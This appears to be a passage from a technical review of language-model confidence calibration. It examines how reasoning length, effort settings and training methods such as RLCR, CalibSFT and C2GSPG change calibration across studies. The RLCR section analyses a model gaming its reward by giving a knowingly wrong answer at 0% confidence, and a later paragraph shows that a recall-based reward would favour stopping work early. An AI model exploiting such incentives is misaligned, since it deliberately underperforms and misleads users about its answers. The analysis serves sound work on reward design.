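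Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 33.8 to 12.6 points, while its accuracy rose by less than 3 points. The other two models' ECE fell by 4 to 5 points. The examples may have taught the models to consider alternatives, or only to sound less sure.

### Confidence after exploring alternatives

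Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested R1-Distill with forced reasoning budgets of up to 3,500 tokens. They used 270 questions, about half on facts and half on mathematics. If the model finished early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, they made it answer.

Without reasoning, AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning and peaked at 0.88. On the factual questions, accuracy hardly changed, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with 200 tokens of reasoning.

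Podolak and Verma infer that the model has no internal estimate of its uncertainty to report, and has to produce one by trying out different answers. In support, they found that a second model could reconstruct similar confidences from the chain of thought alone. But the first model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions even without reasoning, which means that the model already had some information about which answers were right.

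Without reasoning, the model's confidence did not reflect which subject was harder. The model answered 51% of the factual questions correctly but only 27% of the mathematics questions. Its AUROC was 0.66 on facts and 0.59 on mathematics, but only 0.56 on all the questions together. The combined figure can be that low only if confidence was close to useless for comparing answers across the two subjects.

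The model remained overconfident. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it averaged about 95% confidence on its right answers and 80% on its wrong ones. Since 63% of its answers were right, its mean confidence was about 89%, some 26 points above its accuracy.

Semantic entropy over ten short answers gave a good ranking with fewer tokens than long reasoning. It reached an AUROC of 0.88 without any reasoning, using about 220 tokens per question. Stated confidence reached only 0.72 with a similar number of reasoning tokens, though the reasoning made the answers much more accurate.

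### More effort on questions the model keeps getting wrong

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), Mei, Zhang and colleagues varied reasoning effort in o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings for o3-mini and estimated matching token budgets for Claude. They drew questions from five sets, including GPQA and SimpleQA.

One paper concludes that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but averaged over all its questions, more reasoning effort raised accuracy and improved calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points.

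Their conclusion rests partly on the questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. On those questions, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on them is zero by selection, so ECE equals mean confidence, and the rise means that the models became slightly more confident in their wrong answers.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can show this pattern. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions at low effort, and states 50% every time. With high effort, its chance rises to 90% on half of the questions and stays at 50% on the rest, and it states those numbers instead. It now gets 30 questions wrong, 5 that it gave 90% and 25 that it gave 50%. If it also got those 30 wrong at low effort, its mean confidence on them has gone from 50% to

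(5 × 90% + 25 × 50%) / 30 = 57%.

That is a rise of 7 points, the same as o3-mini's, with no miscalibration at either setting. The rise still matters to someone who receives one of the 30 wrong answers, but at low effort the model would have given 50.

SimpleQA provides better evidence for Mei and colleagues' conclusion because the comparison includes every question. High effort raised accuracy only slightly on this benchmark but raised ECE by much more, so confidence must have risen with little gain in accuracy to justify it. However, the models returned fewer usable replies at higher effort, especially on scientific questions, so the results at each setting may cover slightly different questions.

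Mei and colleagues also tried having a fresh copy of the model read the chain of thought and rate the answer. When the prompt told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, most of all on SimpleQA. But Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

### Thinking budgets and expert confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They gave the model 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, whose scientists label each finding with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked it to guess the hidden label.

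Accuracy rose from 41.7% with no thinking to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. On average, the model's labels were too confident by 6% with no thinking and by 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a second set, where the model judged how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

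Overconfidence here means overestimating how sure scientists are of a finding, rather than how likely the model's own answer is to be right. If the model guesses "very high" when the scientists wrote "medium", it has overestimated the strength of the evidence, but it may be quite unsure of its guess. To measure calibration in the usual sense, the researchers would have had to ask the model how likely its label was to be correct.

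The title is also a little too strong, since accuracy fell and then recovered as the budget grew. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the early gain could be chance. Still, the test gives no evidence that thinking longer helps a model judge how well established a scientific claim is. Searching the web helped far more, raising accuracy to 88.3%, although some searches may have found the original sentences with their labels attached.

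### Ranges instead of percentages

A model can also express its uncertainty as a range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. They tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at up to three effort levels on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Two ordinary models served as controls.

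The ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. More effort made the ranges wider, which amounts to lower confidence, but didn't significantly change how often they contained the truth. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 42.6% of the time, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's did so only 9.5% of the time.

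Differences in question difficulty can distort comparisons even when an experiment sets the amount of reasoning. At low effort, with a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's reasoning model usually used its whole budget on thinking and gave no answer to 88.8% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%, compared with 24.2% at high effort, when it answered everything. Hobor and colleagues attribute the difference to the questions it answered at low effort being easier. The same effect could account for some of the wider ranges at high effort, if models gave wider ranges on the harder questions that they had left unanswered at low effort.

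### Confidence before and after solving

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before solving a problem and again after answering it. The table gives ECE in points.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 before | GPT-5.4 after | Claude before | Claude after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (750) | 19.5 | 19.4 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Mathematics (500) | 38.1 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
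| Logic puzzles (400) | 48.3 | 28.6 | 34.1 | 47.2 |

Solving the problem improved calibration in mathematics and made almost no difference on trivia. On logic puzzles, it improved GPT-5.4's calibration and worsened Claude's by a similar amount, and both changes are too large to be due to chance. Claude's AUROC on the puzzles also fell, from 0.767 to 0.695.

Kale suggests that extended reasoning can sometimes create false certainty, but the experiment limited replies to 450 tokens, so neither model reasoned at length. The limit may also have cut off some puzzle answers before the model reached a conclusion, and those would count as wrong. The results do show that a few hundred tokens of reasoning can improve one model's calibration and worsen another's.

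### Why the results disagree

Several of the disagreements shrink once accuracy and confidence are separated. If a model is overconfident in every confidence group, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so

change in confidence = change in accuracy + change in ECE.

The table applies this to results from three of the studies, with figures in points. The last column is an estimate, because the models may have been underconfident in some groups.

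| Comparison | Questions | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | Implied change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues: R1-Distill, no reasoning to full chain | NonambigQA | +3.4 | −16.4 | −13.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues: Qwen2.5-32B to R1-Distill | GPQA | +23.2 | −19.4 | +3.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues: Qwen2.5-32B to R1-Distill | Factual, attempted by both | +0.1 | +4.9 | +5.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues: DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | GPQA | +20.2 | −27.2 | −7.0 |
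| Zeng and colleagues: DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | Factual, attempted by both | +7.1 | −17.9 | −10.8 |
| Mei and colleagues: low to high effort | GPQA | +10.8 | −5.5 | +5.3 |
| Mei and colleagues: low to high effort, o3-mini | Always answered wrongly | 0 | +7 | +7 |

On GPQA, R1-Distill was better calibrated than Qwen2.5 and probably also more confident. The same goes for o3-mini and Claude at high effort. Accuracy rose faster than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed even though the models had become no more cautious. Reports of better calibration and reports of rising confidence can therefore both be correct on tasks like these.

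Reasoning can't raise accuracy much when a model doesn't know a fact, so on recall questions a change in ECE mostly reflects a change in confidence. The studies do conflict on these questions. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model was better calibrated on recall, while Zeng and colleagues found that it was worse, even though both groups compared the same two models, Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill.

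The way the models gave their confidence probably explains part of this. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues used named confidence classes for their main results. When Yoon's team asked for a plain number, R1-Distill's advantage on NonambigQA disappeared (its ECE was 38.0 points, against 37.4 for Qwen2.5). Zeng's questions were also harder. R1-Distill got 7% of SimpleQA right, compared with 49% of NonambigQA, and a model that rarely reports less than 55% confidence will be badly overconfident when nearly all its answers are wrong.

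The results also depend on which reasoning lengths are compared. Calibration improved most clearly between no reasoning and the point where the model would have stopped by itself. Podolak and Verma forced their model to reason, but most of the improvement came in the first few hundred tokens. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain from extending reasoning past its natural end. Mei and colleagues' lowest setting already included some reasoning, so their comparison may have missed the range where reasoning helps most. The Gemini results don't fit this pattern, because overconfidence grew within the first 400 tokens, though the model was estimating something different.

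Newer or larger models may behave differently. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size, and in Zeng's tests the large DeepSeek-R1 improved on recall while the smaller models didn't. But most of these studies used models from early 2025 or before. Hobor and colleagues tested newer ones and found that reasoning effort had no significant effect on how often their ranges contained the true answer. Kale's models are newer still but weren't given room to reason at length. These studies give little basis for predicting how a long chain of thought affects stated percentages in the models of late 2026.

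### Crossing difficulty with reasoning budget

A better experiment would vary both difficulty and the amount of reasoning while keeping the model's weights fixed. Mei and colleagues come close, because they ran the same models at three effort levels on problem sets of very different difficulty. But the sets also differ in subject and format, so any difference in results between them could have causes other than difficulty.

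A researcher could use one kind of problem at four difficulty levels, set by how the problems are constructed or measured in separate runs. The model would attempt every problem at several reasoning budgets, such as 0, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, as well as once with no limit and once with "Wait," added after it stops. Using the same problems at every budget prevents the short budgets from having a larger share of easy ones. The confidence prompt should be identical in every run and specify the event whose probability the model is estimating.

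Average ECE alone can't show whether reasoning for longer improves calibration. The invented numbers below show three possible outcomes of moving from a short reasoning budget to a long one. In all three, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on easy problems and from 20% to 30% on hard ones.

| Effect of longer reasoning | Confidence on easy problems | Confidence on hard problems | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
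| Confidence responds more to difficulty | 90% → 92% | 85% → 50% | 37.5 → 11 | 0.08 → 0.70 |
| Only accuracy changes | 90% → 90% | 85% → 85% | 37.5 → 27.5 | 0.08 → 0.08 |
| Confidence rises everywhere | 90% → 97% | 85% → 95% | 37.5 → 36 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

ECE falls in every row, including the one where the model ends up 95% confident on problems it usually gets wrong. The slope rises only if confidence has started to fall as problems get harder. A researcher would therefore need to report mean confidence and accuracy separately for each combination of difficulty level and reasoning budget.

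Missing answers need care, as they did with DeepSeek in Hobor and colleagues' test. The answer should have its own token allowance, so that thinking can't use it up. Researchers should count the replies that still lack an answer for each combination. The main comparison should include only problems that the model answered at every budget, with the results for all problems reported alongside.

The researcher could also separate the effect of length from that of content by replacing the later part of the chain, on some runs, with text of the same length that restates the problem and considers no alternatives. If confidence on hard problems falls just as much with this filler, length alone can lower it. If confidence falls only with the real reasoning, the model is responding to what it found while reasoning, as Yoon et al. and Podolak and Verma propose.

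## Training models to lower confidence on harder problems

Prompts such as Answer-Free Confidence Estimation can lower a model's confidence without changing its weights, and so can longer reasoning. Since 2025, several groups have also trained models to state better confidences, which has greatly improved average calibration. Most of the published figures pool easy and hard problems, so it is less clear whether the trained models' confidence responds to difficulty or is simply lower.

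### Why rewarding correct answers isn't enough

In reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the model usually attempts a question several times and gets a reward of 1 for each right final answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.3 whether it says it is 30% confident, says it is 90% confident or doesn't state its confidence. Answering "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, so the model does better on average by guessing whenever it has some chance of being right.

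In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 53 to 37 points. If the model was overconfident in every group, its mean confidence rose from about 93% to 100%. After training, it had a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores a model with that accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence on every question. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 40 to 46 points.

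### Adding a Brier penalty

To give the model a reason to lower its confidence, Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. With a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence q, the expected penalty is

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)²

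The squared term disappears only at q = 30%, so that is where the penalty is smallest.

| Stated confidence | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.57 | −0.27 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.40 |

A model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. That earns 0, less than the 0.09 for an honest attempt at 30%. A calibrated attempt with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it doesn't hold for some other penalties. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest attempt at 30% would earn about −0.31, so the deliberately wrong answer would earn more.

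The reward gives a model only a modest incentive to match its confidence to difficulty. On the earlier test, the model gets 95% of the easy half right and 45% of the hard half. If it states 100% confidence on every question, its average penalty is 0.15 above the minimum. Stating 70% on every question reduces the excess to 0.06, so lowering confidence uniformly achieves more than half of the possible improvement. To achieve the rest, the model has to learn which questions are hard.

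RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 3 points, with an accuracy of 62.1%. On the six other datasets, its average ECE was 21 points, less than half that of the model rewarded only for correct answers. Most of the gain came from the reward itself. When told to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, the RLCR model still had an ECE of only 9 points on HotpotQA, but adding such an analysis to the ordinary model left its ECE at 34 points.

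The researchers removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from equal shares of the HotpotQA questions, which gave three levels of difficulty. Their main results pool the three levels. They also average the outside datasets, which range from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level science, so these averages can't show whether calibration improved on the hardest questions. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier score but also trains on the confidence that the model states about its reasoning.

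### The trouble with starting at 95%

Wang, Luo and colleagues traced a weakness of this training to how rarely models state low confidence beforehand. They sampled ten replies per question from three open models, and in each model fewer than 5% of the replies stated confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning works only on replies that the model itself produces, so it has few chances to reward low confidence.

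They show this by treating each possible confidence as an option that the model picks with some probability. The push that training gives an option is

push = probability of picking it × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose a model with a 30% chance of being right states 90% confidence in 99 of every 100 replies and 30% in the other. The push towards 30% is then 0.01 × 0.356, or about 0.0036. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, about 25 times as strong. The training runs compared eight replies to each question, and if only 1 reply in 100 stated 30%, about 92% of these groups would contain no such reply.

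When researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two similar methods, calibration error (ECE) fell from about 25 points to between 8 and 14. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also fell during training, from above 0.70 to below 0.69. The researchers conclude that the model only shifts its confidence among a few dominant values without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. This conclusion is too strong, because RLCR raised average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on their eight mathematics test sets. Training skipped questions where the model's eight replies were all right or all wrong, so the training figures may leave out the questions whose difficulty is easiest to recognise.

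### How CalibSFT works

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence. The model first answers each of about 37,000 mathematics questions 50 times. Each reply then gets a target confidence:

target = 0.5 × share of the 50 replies that were right + 0.5 × (1 if this reply is right, 0 if it is wrong)

If the model solves a question 30% of the time, its right replies get a confidence target of 65% and its wrong ones get 15%. The average target is 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 15 = 30%, so a model that can't tell its right replies from its wrong ones would still do best by stating 30%.

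Because 61% of these targets were exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers drew the same number of replies for every target value. During fine-tuning, the model learned the new confidence from all the chosen replies, but learned the reasoning and answers only from the correct ones. This trained it to give low confidence on its own mistakes without training it to repeat them.

Drawing equal numbers changes the mix of right and wrong replies, so the 30% average no longer holds exactly. Fine-tuning alone calibrated the model poorly on very easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model got 94.6% right, but its ECE rose from 3 to 31 points, nearly all of it from underconfidence. RLCR then brought ECE back down to 3 points.

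### Easier and harder sets

The table compares RLCR with and without CalibSFT beforehand. The mathematics sets resemble the training questions, and the others are outside the training domain.

| Test | Accuracy, %: RLCR → with CalibSFT | ECE, points: RLCR → with CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.80 → 90.35 | 7.53 → 3.89 |
| MinervaMath | 51.75 → 51.93 | 23.05 → 12.00 |
| AIME 2026 | 47.81 → 52.60 | 23.19 → 12.04 |
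| TriviaQA | 55.24 → 55.25 | 23.30 → 10.71 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 31.75 → 42.25 | 29.09 → 7.75 |
| NQOpen (factual questions) | 23.32 → 23.80 | 52.43 → 30.89 |

With RLCR alone, the model was underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident on MinervaMath, the two sets that gave the earlier slope of about 0.25. With CalibSFT, based on the ECE, mean confidence was at least 86.5% on MATH-500 and at most 63.9% on MinervaMath. Confidence therefore fell by at least 22.5 points between the two sets while accuracy fell by 38.4 points, so the slope was at least 0.59. This is good evidence that the training made confidence fall more as problems got harder, although the two sets also differ in content.

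The result doesn't hold for every training method. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull a model's weights in conflicting directions, and they train the two separately. Adding CalibSFT to their method cut ECE on MinervaMath from 29.05 to 8.83 points but raised it on AIME 2026 from 10.41 to 14.52. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so changes on that set could be partly luck. Across five training methods and 16 test sets, CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of 80 comparisons.

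Outside mathematics, RLCR cut average ECE from 31.2 to 18.2 points, but confidence still responded weakly to difficulty on factual questions. Accuracy was about 31 points lower on NQOpen than on TriviaQA. If the model was overconfident throughout NQOpen, its confidence was at most 11 points lower there than on TriviaQA with CalibSFT, and at most 3 points lower without it. Some of the remaining overconfidence may come from grading, since a language model judged the TriviaQA answers while NQOpen required matching text.

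The researchers also compared the mean confidence on each question with the share of correct replies. This is closer to a test of difficulty than a single figure for a whole set. The average squared gap fell from 0.106 to 0.087 on mathematics and from 0.275 to 0.187 outside mathematics, but they don't report it by difficulty level. MinervaMath and AIME are harder than the average training question, but the training questions ranged from ones the model always solved to ones it never did, so the results don't test a level of difficulty that was missing from training.

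CalibSFT made the model's confidence more useful for deciding which answers to accept. When the confidence threshold was set so that at most 10% of accepted mathematics answers would be wrong, the RLCR model could answer 62.6% of questions with CalibSFT and 31.4% without it.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes the repeated numbers to models writing their confidence as text. It argues that training can't adjust a written number directly, and that changing the reward won't fix this. Its method replaces the written number with a value that training can adjust directly. CalibSFT's results suggest that written numbers can still improve a good deal. On mathematics, the three most common confidence values made up 68% of the RLCR model's replies without CalibSFT and 21% with it.

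### Knights and Knaves

*C2GSPG* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) used Knights and Knaves puzzles, which get harder as characters are added. Each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out which is which from what they say. There are 8 possible assignments with three characters and 128 with seven.

Their method measures confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the whole reply, instead of asking the model for a number. It adds a term to training that pushes this mean up for right replies and down for wrong ones. They prove that when answers are either right or wrong, this term and the ordinary reward push in the same direction. That doesn't necessarily contradict Ma and colleagues, because here making a reply more likely is the same as making the model more confident in it.

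They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on all the levels together. The table compares C2GSPG with GRPO, a standard method, and AR-Lopti, the most accurate of the alternatives they tested.

| Method | Accuracy, %: 3 characters | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Overall accuracy, % | Pooled ECE, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.7 | 44.9 | 34.5 | 31.9 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 49.7 |
| AR-Lopti | 73.2 | 64.9 | 54.1 | 49.5 | 41.3 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
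| C2GSPG | 86.0 | 88.0 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 12.6 |

The table gives accuracy for each level but calibration only for all levels together. If the models were overconfident in every group, mean confidence was about 88% with GRPO, 91% with AR-Lopti and 92% with C2GSPG, and the whole drop in ECE came from higher accuracy. Even a pooled ECE of zero wouldn't show that confidence fell on the larger puzzles.

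Training covered every level from three to seven characters, so the test also can't show what happens on larger puzzles. The method's results in mathematics are less encouraging. On six test sets, the version trained most strongly for calibration had an ECE of 46.4 points, compared with 50.1 for GRPO. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that calibration was much better on the training questions than on the test questions.

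### Models that began checking their work

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, used a simpler method. They had two small models answer a sample of GSM8K training questions ten times each, then fine-tuned the models to state the share of correct answers to each question as their confidence. They trained only on the tokens of the confidence statement and included no examples of better reasoning.

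The models' reasoning changed anyway. The Llama model began to write phrases such as "recalculate", and the share of its replies that GPT-4.1 classified as including self-checking rose from less than 1.5% to 20%. After training, the replies with the lowest confidence were nearly five times as long as the average reply had been before training. Hard problems produce longer replies even without this training, but that can't explain the rise in self-checking.

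Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and ECE fell from 20.7 to 5.7 points. The improvement carried over to MATH-500, which is harder and wasn't part of the training. Accuracy there rose from 41.2% to 56.6%, and ECE fell from 47.3 to 17.8 points. Confidence dropped on both sets, but if the model was still overconfident in every group on MATH-500, its mean confidence there was about 74%, at most 3 points lower than on GSM8K, even though its accuracy was 15 points lower.

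An experiment with random labels supports this reading. When Jang and colleagues replaced the real success rates with random confidences, ECE on GSM8K was only about 5 points higher than with the real rates, so two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on knowing which questions were hard. Most of the extra reply length disappeared with random labels, which suggests that the longer replies did depend on knowing this.

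### What nobody has tested yet

One could test harder levels directly by training a model on puzzles with three to five characters and reporting the signed gap and slope on puzzles with six and seven.

RLCR, CalibSFT, C2GSPG and Jang's method also provide no evidence about confidence in completeness. All four train on questions where the model gives one answer, and its confidence is in that answer being right. A model trained this way might become more cautious in general, which would lower its ECE on MuSoBench even if its confidence did not change with the number of solutions. A researcher could check this by varying the number of solutions and asking a trained model separately how confident it is that its answers are valid and that they are complete.

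Training directly on completeness would require many problems that the model can finish. If only 3% of its lists are complete, stating 0% confidence on every problem gives an expected penalty just 0.0009 above the minimum, so training would do little to teach it which lists are complete.

Using recall instead avoids this, but the proof behind RLCR covers only answers that are right or wrong. Suppose the reward is recall − (confidence − recall)². A model that always finds 40% of the solutions and states 40% confidence gets a reward of 0.40. If it searches further, finds everything half the time and only 10% otherwise, and can't tell which has happened, its expected reward is highest when it states 55%, but that is only 0.55 − 0.45² = 0.35. Training on this reward would therefore favor stopping early, even though searching further finds more solutions on average. In this example, halving the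 penalty would raise the expected reward for the longer search to 0.45, making it the better choice. The reward would also have to be designed so that a model couldn't increase it by listing every candidate.
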